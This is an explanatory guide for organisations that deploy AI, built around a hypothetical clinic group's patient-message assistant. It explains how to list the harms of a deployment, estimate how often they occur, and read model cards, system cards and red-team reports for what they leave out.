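# What AI Deployers Need to Know About Harms in Their Own Settings, Beyond Developer Documentation

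## Developers, vendors and deployers, and the documents that pass between them

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not build it. A hospital or a bank buys a product from one company, and the product runs on a model that another company trained. Much of what the buyer can learn about that model comes from documents its makers wrote, such as model cards, records of the training data, system cards and reports of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Those makers have usually never met the buyer's staff or customers. Anyone who uses AI in work that affects other people therefore has a practical need to know how much they can learn from these documents about the harm their own use could cause, and where they can find the rest of the information.

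A hypothetical group of clinics receives 40,000 messages a month from patients. All figures about the group are invented. Patients write about repeat prescriptions, test results and appointment times, and occasionally about chest pain. An AI company has trained a general-purpose language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A software firm has built a message assistant on that model and sells it to clinics. For this group, the assistant flags messages that look urgent, so that a nurse sees them first, and drafts replies for staff to check and send.

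### The three parties, the model, the system and the setting

The AI company here is the *developer*, the organisation that builds and trains a model. The software firm is the *vendor*, which builds a product on a model and sells it. The clinic group is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers one to its own customers. *Supplier* means the developer or the vendor, whichever the deployer is dealing with. Statutes define these roles in different ways.

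The *model* is only the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface, though people often call the whole product "the model". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. In the clinics' assistant, the rest of the system includes the vendor's standing instructions, the link to patient records, the cut-off above which a message counts as urgent, and the screen where the nurse sees the flag.

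These parts change how the product behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that when Anthropic tested the model inside its own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that a system supplies to the model along with the user's words) improved its handling of harmful requests. Fable and Mythos are two systems built on the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training sets), but Mythos has looser safeguards in certain fields and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors.

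The *setting* is the task, people, workflow, checks and consequences surrounding the system in one deployment. For the clinics, it includes which patients write and in what languages, how many nurses work on a Sunday, how long an unflagged message waits, and what happens to a patient whose message waited too long. Another clinic group could buy the same assistant and use it in a quite different setting.

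### When roles overlap or change

One firm can be both developer and vendor. OpenAI sells a set of healthcare products to hospitals, and Tech Defused's *OpenAI rolls out healthcare AI suite* reported that all of them ran on the company's own GPT-5.2 models. Anthropic trains Mythos 5.1 and also sells Claude Security, a product that uses it to scan code for vulnerabilities. A buyer can then ask the same company about both the model and the product, so information doesn't have to pass from a developer to a separate vendor. The company still doesn't see what happens in the buyer's wards or offices.

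Roles can also change after the purchase. Suppose the clinic group's IT department fine-tunes the model, training it further on three years of old messages and the nurses' decisions on each. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, warns that a developer's measures against biased or harmful outputs may not hold after someone fine-tunes or otherwise adapts a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) explicitly excludes custom fine-tuning from its scope. The clinic group has now taken on a developer's role, probably without a developer's testing staff, and the original developer's test results describe a model the clinics no longer run.

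Smaller changes have a similar effect on the vendor's own tests. If the clinics rewrite the vendor's instructions or move the cut-off for urgency, those tests no longer describe the system in use, even though the model is the same.

### What each document was for

The documentation formats now in use are older than the assistants they accompany. Two date from 2018, and the papers that introduced them used examples of datasets and models that each served one narrow task.

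Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled *Datasheets for Datasets* on the sheets that come with even the simplest electronic components, which list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote questions for people who make datasets, covering motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. For example, they ask who paid for the data, whether it is a sample and of what, and whether the people in it consented. They refined the list over about a year, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. Those teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the other sections.

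Dataset documentation of this kind had two main readers: the dataset's creator, whom the questions were meant to prompt to think, and the "dataset consumer", who chooses data to train or test a model. The clinic group, a buyer two steps down the chain, is neither, though Gebru and colleagues did hope that policymakers and affected communities would find datasheets useful. Later versions kept the purpose and changed the form. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) put more than 20 data cards into use before describing them, in *Data Cards*, as structured summaries for everyone involved with a dataset over its life. Datasheets remain standard advice, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that no training dataset should enter a registry without one.

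A *model card* documents a trained model much as a datasheet documents a dataset. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. They wanted results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide poor performance on a small group. In one of their two examples, a smile detector for photographs, a much larger share of the faces labelled as smiling were not smiling among older men than in other groups. They concluded that the detector might suit an app that picks out cheerful photographs but might not suit a diverse audience. The first version of their other example, a toxic-comment classifier, performed poorly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly. They took this as a reason to update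 the card with every release.

Unlike the datasheet, the model card had deployers among its intended readers from the start. Mitchell and colleagues listed organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology, as well as people affected by a model's outputs. A model card for the clinics' urgency flag would give the rate of missed urgent messages for older patients, for patients writing in a second language, and for patients in both groups. The format fits a general-purpose language model less well than a smile detector, which has one known use to test. A language model's developer cannot list all the uses vendors will find for it, let alone break down the errors for each.

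The researchers also acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought a standard strict enough to prevent misleading cards was unlikely, at least in the near term. They therefore called model cards "one transparency tool among many", alongside outside audits and adversarial testing. The format spread anyway. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each of the two founding papers and notes that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has adopted the card. Neither fact shows how fully developers fill the cards in.

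The *system card* began as a remedy for the model card's narrow focus. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (February 2022), Procope, Cheema and colleagues, all at Meta, pointed out that a product such as Meta's content ranking passes data through several models, some ordinary software and sometimes human reviewers, so a card for any one model does not show how these parts interact. They proposed an overview page with a diagram of the components, links to the individual model cards, and a walk through the system with an example input. They intended it for expert reviewers and for members of the public curious about what they see on screen.

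Since then, "system card" has come to mean a rather different document. OpenAI cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration for its GPT-4 report, which dealt with the risks of one model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI describes the card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 family of models, as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce safety risks before deployment. Anthropic's September 2026 card runs to about 210 pages, with chapters on catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's own behavior and its capabilities. The word "system" can mislead deployers, because in these cards it means the developer's model and safeguards, and sometimes the developer's own chat service. The developer's card does not cover the vendor's message assistant, which is a different system.

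*Red-team reports* describe deliberate attempts to make an AI model or system behave harmfully. They come from yet another tradition, in which a group plays the attacker to find weaknesses in a plan or an organisation. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They worked with early versions of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to guide further tests and fixes. The developer is therefore the first to use red-team results, to decide what to fix before launch. Outsiders often see the results afterwards, as part of a system card.

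Documents also have to pass from vendor to deployer. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI recommended that companies building on its models give end users detailed documentation of their own systems' capabilities and limitations. A vendor therefore reads the developer's documents and writes the next set. Winecoff and Bogen observe that no single form of documentation serves all these readers equally well, and that a long technical report that suits AI researchers may help others little.

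### Who can know what

Even perfect documents would not be enough for a deployer to judge harm, because harm depends on the setting as well as the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that the context of use plays a key role in whether content does harm, and that its assessment of harmful content left this context out. For example, a threat to kill someone is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a piece of fiction.

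The clinics' case works the same way. Suppose one message in 100 is urgent, or 400 a month, and the assistant fails to flag one urgent message in 20, so it misses 20 a month. If nurses read every message on the day it arrives, flagged or not, those 20 patients lose a few hours. If unflagged messages go into a queue that staff reach after three days, they wait three days, and one of them may have a blood clot. The model, the system and the error rate are identical in both cases, so no one could tell from the suppliers' test results how long the patients would wait.

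The information needed to foresee such an outcome lies in three places.

| Party | Knows or can find out | Cannot see from its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What went into the training data; how the model did in the developer's tests; which attacks the red team tried; when the model will change | The vendor's instructions and cut-off; who the patients are; how long their messages wait |
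| Vendor | The assistant's instructions, filters and cut-off; its results in the vendor's tests; complaints from other clinics | Training data and tests that the developer has not disclosed; staffing at each clinic; what became of the patients |
| Deployer (the clinic group) | Patients' ages and languages; who reads which messages, and when; what happened to patients afterwards | Training data; unpublished test results; changes to the model or the assistant that no supplier has announced |

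An 80-year-old woman might write to a clinic's AI assistant, in her second language, that her chest is "tired". The model's training largely determines whether it treats the phrase as a symptom. Whether the assistant flags her message also depends on the vendor's cut-off, and whether she comes to harm depends on how soon someone at the clinic reads it. Someone at the developer, the vendor or the clinic could do their own job carefully and still not see the danger.

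Some of the blanks in the table exist only because nobody has passed the information on. For example, the developer could tell the clinics more about its training data. But it could not tailor its documents to the clinics' Sunday rota, since it may have thousands of customers, many of whom will arrive after the documents are published. According to Tech Defused, OpenAI had worked with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who reviewed over 600,000 outputs from its healthcare models. No clinic group could produce evidence on that scale, which is a good reason to read what developers publish, but this evidence cannot show how long a message waits at one clinic.

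Other information does not exist until people use the system. The share of urgent messages that the assistant misses at these clinics depends on the model, the cut-off and the way these patients write together, so none of the three parties knows it until somebody measures it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives an example of how such knowledge comes about. It describes a pilot with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. OpenAI developed the model. Be My Eyes built it into an app that describes photographs and offered the app to its own users, so it was both the product's builder and its deployer. The pilot started in March 2023 with nearly 200 testers and had 16,000 by September, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers reported basic errors in a confident tone, including a menu item that was not on the menu,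 which a sighted user might have caught at a glance. Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the app for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Testers also wanted to know what the people around them looked like, so they kept asking for descriptions of faces, which OpenAI had reason to restrict. OpenAI responded by designing safeguards that would let the app describe a face without naming the person.

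## Describing the setting and listing the harms that could occur in it

A deployer should list the harms that could occur in its own setting before it reads what suppliers have written, because readers can notice an omission only if they know what ought to be there. A clinic manager who opens a model card without that knowledge will see test scores, many of them good, but will not be able to tell which test is missing.

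In an early experiment, *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients and asked six oncologists to assess the drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one rating, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or misstated how urgent the case was. Errors of medical knowledge mattered less, and the researchers warned against treating scores on medical board exams as a substitute for clinical judgment. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer that had listed "the reply plays down an emergency" as a possible harm would have known that exam scores did not measure that risk.

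*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk et al., 2023) calls a possible source of trouble a hazard, the bad outcome itself a harm, and the likelihood and impact of that outcome a risk. At the clinics, a draft with the wrong dose is a hazard and an overdose is a harm. The risk depends on what happens between the draft and the overdose, so the list of harms has to start from a description of the setting.

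### What the description should contain

For most deployments, one or two pages are enough to describe the setting and list the harms that could occur in it. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to write a similar document, called a fundamental rights impact assessment.

"Handles patient messages" is too vague a description of the *task*, because the assistant has two tasks that go wrong in different ways. It can fail to flag an urgent message, and it can draft a wrong or incomplete reply. The description should also cover how staff actually use the product. If receptionists have started pasting in notes of phone calls for it to sort, that is a third task the vendor may never have tested.

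Derczynski and colleagues offer a checklist of five groups of *people affected*: the model's provider, its developers, people who read the output, people who publish it, and people whom the text describes. Patients read the clinics' replies, and the clinic group in effect publishes them. The people described are easy to forget. For example, a patient may write about her husband's drinking, and he may never learn that a draft about him exists. The checklist has no obvious place for patients whose messages move down the queue because the assistant flagged someone else's message.

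The description should state how many messages arrive in each language. If 5% are in Portuguese, that is 2,000 a month, and the clinics should know who on the staff could tell whether a Portuguese reply is right. Automatic filters are an uncertain safeguard here because, as Derczynski and colleagues point out, they often work only in languages with plenty of training data.

To estimate *volume*, a deployer has to decide what to count. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software at a large New York health system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found rates between 12% and 20% in several other live trials. A draft that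 nobody sends cannot give a patient the wrong dose, though it still takes someone time to read. The right count is therefore all 40,000 messages when assessing flags, but only the drafts that staff use when assessing wrong replies.

The description should also say *who acts on the output*. A flag reorders the queue without anyone's approval, while a draft does nothing until a member of staff sends it. The description should include that person's job, because a physician, a nurse and a receptionist will notice different mistakes.

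Under *checks*, "staff review every reply" describes a policy, and practice may differ. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that surveyed clinicians reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and that those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey could not establish whether clinicians were skimming the safe passages and reading the risky ones closely. The clinics should write down how many replies one nurse reviews in an hour and how review changes on the busiest day of the week.

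Some checks also cannot catch omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules for AI use in New York's courts, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A reviewer can look up an invented case but has to redo the work to find a missing one, because nothing in the draft points to it. A reply to a patient that explains a rash clearly but leaves out "come in today" is also an error of omission, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's drafts were less likely than physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in. A second AI model may not solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy to help language models spot omissions in clinical notes, and none made detection good enough to use on individual notes.

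*Reversal* concerns how long the clinics have to correct an error and how they would find out about it. They can correct a wrong appointment time with a second message, but a patient who reads a wrong dose at breakfast may have taken it by nine, before a correction arrives.

Finally, the description should record *anything added to the model*, including further training. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a system at a large Dutch hospital in 2024 that sorted messages into four types: general, results, medications and paperwork. The model received each message with instructions for its type and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and current medicines. Each addition brings its own hazards. The four types, for example, did not include emergencies. Even a flawless model can draft a wrong reply from an out-of-date medication list, or from a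 leaflet that document search retrieves after the clinics have withdrawn it. If the assistant has a tool for booking and cancelling appointments, its mistakes can change a patient's appointments as well as the text of a reply.

### Ways of drawing up the list

After describing the setting, a deployer can start its list of harms from an existing catalogue of risks. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), one of several such catalogues, groups risks by whether they originate in the system's input, the model's processing (inference), its output, or outside the technology. Each entry explains the risk and why it matters, gives a public example if there is one, and points to the equivalent in other catalogues. IBM has used the atlas to start conversations with companies that are considering AI. A company decides which risks are relevant, plans how to handle them, and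 can record that the others do not apply. A companion toolkit uses a language model to pick out the risks most related to a particular use.

A catalogue helps deployers avoid forgetting a whole category of harm, but its entries are general. The atlas entry on hallucination (a model's production of false content) describes how this can mislead users. The clinics have to turn that into "the draft states a dose that is not in the patient's record" before anyone can test for it. Catalogues can also merge harms that people experience as different. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected harms from Reddit users' comments and compared them with expert lists. It found four distinct kinds of privacy harm where a well-known catalogue from MIT has one. It also identified grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert list it reviewed.

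Derczynski and colleagues similarly considered catalogues too broad for assessing a single deployment and model cards too narrow, because many models share the same risks. Each of their *Risk Cards* describes one risk in a reusable form: a name and description, its place in existing catalogues, who could suffer what kind of harm, what must happen for the harm to occur, and a sample prompt with a harmful output. An assessor describes the application, selects the cards that fit it, and then tries to produce each failure by hand. The starter set includes "bad medical advice" and "not reacting to intent to self-harm", both of which belong on the clinics' list.

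The most useful field for a deployer is the one describing what must happen before harm occurs. For a wrong dose, the clinics would write that a staff member sends the draft unchanged and the patient follows it, and they could intervene at either step. The format is less suited to harmful omissions. A sample prompt and output can illustrate a wrong dose, but when the assistant fails to flag a message, there is no harmful text to show. Each card must also include a citation or a realistic scenario of harm, which excludes speculation but may also exclude new problems. The starter set is in English, with examples from models available around the end of 2022. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that manual testing is expensive and that documenting a risk does not by itself reduce it.

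A third starting point is a summary of one use. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, ran three focus groups with 12 people in all and designed a short, visual card based on what the participants asked for. The card begins with the purpose of the use, the technical capability behind it, the sector, the deployer and the people subject to it. It then lists benefits, risks paired with countermeasures, data and models, and whom to contact about a problem.

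They then tested the card on 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. The test used two hypothetical supermarket systems, a face-recognition checkout and a number-plate reader. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and after reading each document wrote an email for or against adopting that system. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Compliance experts averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report, and needed about seven and a half minutes with the card and ten with the report. Members of the public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and 70% of them preferred the card. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

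The result supports keeping the clinics' final list short. It doesn't show that a card helps anyone find harms, because the researchers had decided which risks to include before the participants saw either document.

The remaining way to identify harms is to ask people, such as nurses who know which messages confuse them and patients who know what they leave out when they write. *ECHO* (2025) proposes using a grid for these discussions, with the affected parties down the side and sources of bias along the top. In its hiring example, the parties were applicants, groups of applicants, developers and the company. Participants linked each pairing of party and bias source to harms such as lost opportunity or extra work.

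People report different harms depending on when they are asked. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a 12-month study of staff who used an AI system in cancer radiotherapy, based on five workshops and 24 interviews. In the second month, staff raised only isolated worries about "shortcuts creeping in". Signs of lasting harm, such as lost skill and narrower autonomy, became more visible later, so a single round of interviews before launch would probably have missed them. Interviews are also poor at finding harms that no individual can see. A patient knows that her own message waited, but not that messages in her language wait longer on average. Reddit users likewise seldom mentioned society-wide harms such as environmental damage, which expert catalogues cover better.

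For the clinics, I would be wrong to treat these as rivals.

The Reddit comparison suggests that experts and users each find harms the other misses. Staff and patients could list harms before they see a catalogue, so that its headings don't shape their answers, and then use the catalogue to check for whole categories they overlooked.

### Estimating how many harms to expect

A long list needs some sense of scale. A simple multiplication supplies one:

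**Expected harms = volume × share of cases in which the harm can arise × failure rate × share of failures not caught**

Suppose 2% of the clinics' 40,000 monthly messages, or 800, ask about doses. If the assistant drafts a wrong answer to 3% of those, there are 24 wrong drafts a month. If staff catch three-quarters of them, 6 patients a month receive a wrong answer about a dose. If staff catch only a quarter, 18 patients do, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

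The example assumes that staff work from the draft every time. If they used drafts as rarely as the New York staff did, the 6 would fall to about 1. The result is also an average, so some months will be worse. It counts wrong answers that reach patients, some of whom will notice the mistake or come to no harm. To work out how many errors the assistant has added, the clinics also need to know how many wrong answers nurses gave before it arrived.

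Each factor must apply to the cases left by the previous factors. The failure rate must be the rate for questions about doses, which may be far from the rate for all messages. Likewise, the catch rate must be the rate for the kinds of errors the model makes. Suppose 12 of the 24 wrong drafts contain absurd doses, which staff always catch, and 12 contain plausible ones, of which they catch half. Then 6 wrong answers reach patients. If the developer releases a better model that no longer makes the absurd errors, the failure rate halves to 1.5%, but the share not caught doubles to 50%, and 6 wrong answers still reach patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a second reader improves safety only when it does not fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons.

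The clinics can calculate the first two factors from their own records. The second is a *base rate*, meaning how common something is among the cases a system handles. A supplier may have evidence on the third, which the clinics can refine by testing the system on their own messages. No developer can supply the fourth, because it depends on who reviews the drafts and under what conditions.

Experiments show that the share of AI errors people catch can vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, and inexperienced readers 19.8%. Without a wrong suggestion, both groups rated about 80% correctly. Reading mammograms is different from checking messages, and the researchers had planted the errors.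 But if the clinics' staff caught wrong doses at those rates, 13 a month would get through at the higher rate and 19 at the lower.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, may be closer to the clinics' case. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those less on average. An earlier study of 223 dermatologists found much less reliance on AI. Clinicians can also make the same error as the AI without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it and in 19 of 47 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant.

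Williams objects to leaving such measurement to the people who use the tools. He argues that courts and bar associations leave evaluating AI to those least able to do it, including legal aid clinics, when researchers should be building shared evidence. His argument is fair for failure rates, which many deployers could pool. Researchers could also find out which errors are generally hard to spot. But they would still have to observe these nurses, with this workload, to learn how many wrong doses the nurses miss.

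A count also doesn't measure *severity*. If 400 drafts a month are a little curt and 6 give a wrong dose, the curt drafts are far more common but hardly matter. There may be only 20 missed urgent messages a month, but a single one could be fatal. The clinics could multiply each count by a severity score, but the score would hide a judgment about how many curt replies equal one death. It is more honest to keep the count and the worst plausible outcome in separate columns and let the people responsible debate them.

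### The table of harms

The result is a one-page table. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are uncomfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", so monthly counts are a sensible choice. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry and will be common in a first version. The last column matters most, because the clinics can use it to see what to look for in the suppliers' documents and what to find out for themselves.

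| Harm | Who bears it, and how bad it could be | Expected count a month | Facts still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff send a draft with a wrong dose | Patient; serious, and irreversible once taken | 6, or 18 if staff catch only a quarter | Error rate on dose questions; share that staff catch; age of the medication lists |
| The assistant does not flag an urgent message | Patient; possibly fatal | Up to 20 | Miss rate by age and language; longest wait for an unflagged message |
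| A reply leaves out the advice to come in | Patient; possibly fatal | Unknown | How often drafts omit it; whether reviewers notice |
| A reply in Portuguese is wrong or unclear | Patient; ranges from confusion to injury | Unknown | Supplier's test results in Portuguese; which staff can read the reply |
| A reply reveals private facts to a relative who shares the account | Patient; irreversible | Unknown | Which parts of the record the assistant uses; how many accounts families share |
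| Correcting drafts takes longer than writing replies | Staff, and patients who wait | Unknown | Minutes per reply before and after launch |
| Nurses get worse at spotting urgent messages unaided | Nurses, later patients; slow to appear | No monthly count | Results of occasional sorting sessions without flags |

Evidence supports including the sixth row, though it may look trivial beside the others. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. At the clinics, that time would come out of the hours when nurses read unflagged messages, so a higher number in the sixth row could also raise the number in the second.

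## Reading model cards and dataset documentation for what they leave out

The clinics can check a model card against their table of harms one harm at a time, marking each fact that the harm depends on as answered, partly answered or absent. "Answered" should mean that the clinics could copy the information into their table without guessing. "Partly answered" covers information about a similar case, such as an earlier model or a broader task. A general warning that the model can make mistakes counts as neither, because it is true of every model.

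### One card and one harm

Suppose the clinics' assistant runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the harm in question is a draft with a wrong dose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) recommends the model for agentic workflows (in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself), coding, and business processes that run for weeks. It refers readers to an earlier model's card for known limitations, acceptable uses and the approach to evaluation. That card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), lists the kinds of benchmark, or standard test, that the company ran: reasoning, images and other media, tool use, performance in several languages, and long inputs.

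| Fact the clinics need | What Google provides | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the test results describe, and when | Results for Gemini 3.5 Flash as of May 2026 | Answered |
| Whether drafting medical advice is an intended use | Business use in general; no health example among those listed | Partly answered |
| Known weaknesses that could affect doses | A reference to the earlier model's card | Partly answered at most |
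| Performance in Portuguese | Benchmarks in several languages | Partly answered |
| Error rate on questions about doses | No dosing test among the listed kinds of benchmark | Absent |
| Share of wrong doses that staff catch | Nothing | Absent |
| Age of the clinics' medication lists | Nothing | Absent |

The documentation fully covers only one of the seven facts, and that one helps only if the clinics know which model their assistant uses. Google has since released other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, which are listed on Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*. No developer could fill in the last two rows, so it would be unfair to blame Google for them.

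Google regularly refers readers to an older model card for known limitations, including in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as a source of essential information, "including known limitations". A reference is still better than omitting the limitations, because readers learn which older document applies, but they don't learn whether the newer model has each weakness to the same degree.

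A card for a medical model can settle more. Google offers MedGemma, a set of models, to companies that build healthcare software. Google DeepMind's *High-dimensional medical imaging* warns that MedGemma's outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis, patient management or treatment recommendations, and that builders must validate and adapt the models for their own use. The clinics could mark the second row "answered", because an unmodified MedGemma is not meant for dose advice. Elsewhere, Google lists triage and patient interviewing among MedGemma's possible uses, provided that the builder validates the product. The urgency flag may therefore be an intended use, even though the dose drafts are not. Neither statement includes an error rate.

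### What model cards usually contain

The largest surveys of model cards cover the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 450,000 cards that were on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections duplicated one of 2,672 originals.

A second study of the same snapshot suggests that this comes from unfilled templates rather than mass copying. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had risk sections. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the default template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any actual risks.

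The figures in these surveys, including the 2%, describe the average card on Hugging Face, and a vendor choosing a model for clinics is unlikely to pick an average model. Anyone can upload a model there, and many cards describe hobby projects, experiments or slight variations on someone else's model. A card that nobody reads counts as much as the card for a model with a million users. The surveys also exclude models that companies do not offer for download, such as Gemini.

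Popular models and datasets have better documentation. *RiskRAG* cites an earlier analysis of 32,000 model cards that found risk sections in 17% of all cards and 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. The gap is wider for datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards and found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A clinic group should expect a commercial model's card to be much fuller than the Hugging Face average, but it has no reason to assume that the card covers risks well, because most of the popular models in the earlier analysis had no risk section and a filled section may still be useless.

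The entries also vary in quality. Some developers in the catalog study wrote only that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Others reported trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 100 English words. The clinics could use that warning immediately by counting how many patients write longer messages. Such detail seems to be rare. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn from ethics guidelines and documentation standards. All ten cards covered the quality of data, training or results, but the study found few descriptions of the factors that make a model more or less accurate. The sample is small, though five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised.

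### Which risks developers write about

In the catalog study, Rao and colleagues also examined whether developers worry about the right risks. They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards, which covered 2,863 distinct risks. They then sorted all the mentions into categories and compared them with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. On a sample of 50 risks, the model's sorting agreed with human labels 84% of the time.

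Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about models failing or lacking some ability (37%). Both problems also occurred in practice, making up 27% and 24% of the incidents. The differences between mentions and incidents are larger in other categories.

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
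| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues concluded that both developers and researchers neglect these harms, probably because they depend on how people choose to use a model. The clinics' table has the same gap. Someone could use a chatbot to write a convincing message in a patient's name requesting a repeat prescription for a drug that sells well on the street. The clinics would find nothing about this in a card that covers only the assistant's own errors.

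However, the incident column does not show how often each harm occurs, because the database relies on published reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events. A wrong dose in a reply to one patient usually does not make the news, unlike a scam with a faked video of a politician. The columns also show shares, so a developer who writes at length about bias lowers the share of every other topic without caring any less about those topics.

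The overreliance row matters most for the dose harm, yet fewer than one in 100 of the developers' mentions concerned that kind of problem. Incident reports may also understate it, because a journalist can see the wrong reply but can't see that a nurse skimmed it.

*RiskRAG* also introduces a tool of the same name, which drafts a model's risk section by retrieving relevant entries from other model cards and from incident reports. The researchers asked 50 developers to argue for adopting a model in a hiring system, and 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card for the task. Such a tool can remind a developer of a forgotten risk. But a risk taken from a similar model's card doesn't include any measurement of the model being documented, so the clinics would still have no error rate.

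### How much the largest developers disclose

For commercial models, the most detailed evidence comes from an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earned a point for each one its disclosures satisfied. Seven companies prepared reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers.

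The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. A vendor can therefore, to some extent, choose to build on a better-documented model.

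The total matters less to the clinics than the topics.

| Topic | Average score | What the clinics might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | How much of the text is in Portuguese |
| How the developer acquired the data | 31% | Whether it includes users' own conversations |
| Usage | 25% | How many people use the model for health questions |
| Impact | 29% | Which products and large organisations use it |
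| Change log | All 13 companies | Whether the model changed last month |
| Measures against misuse and attacks, including those for outside developers and enterprises, with guidance on responsible use | 75% | Which safeguards the vendor should switch on |

Companies disclosed the most where the information helps customers use the product, and the least about what went into it. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the properties of their training data.

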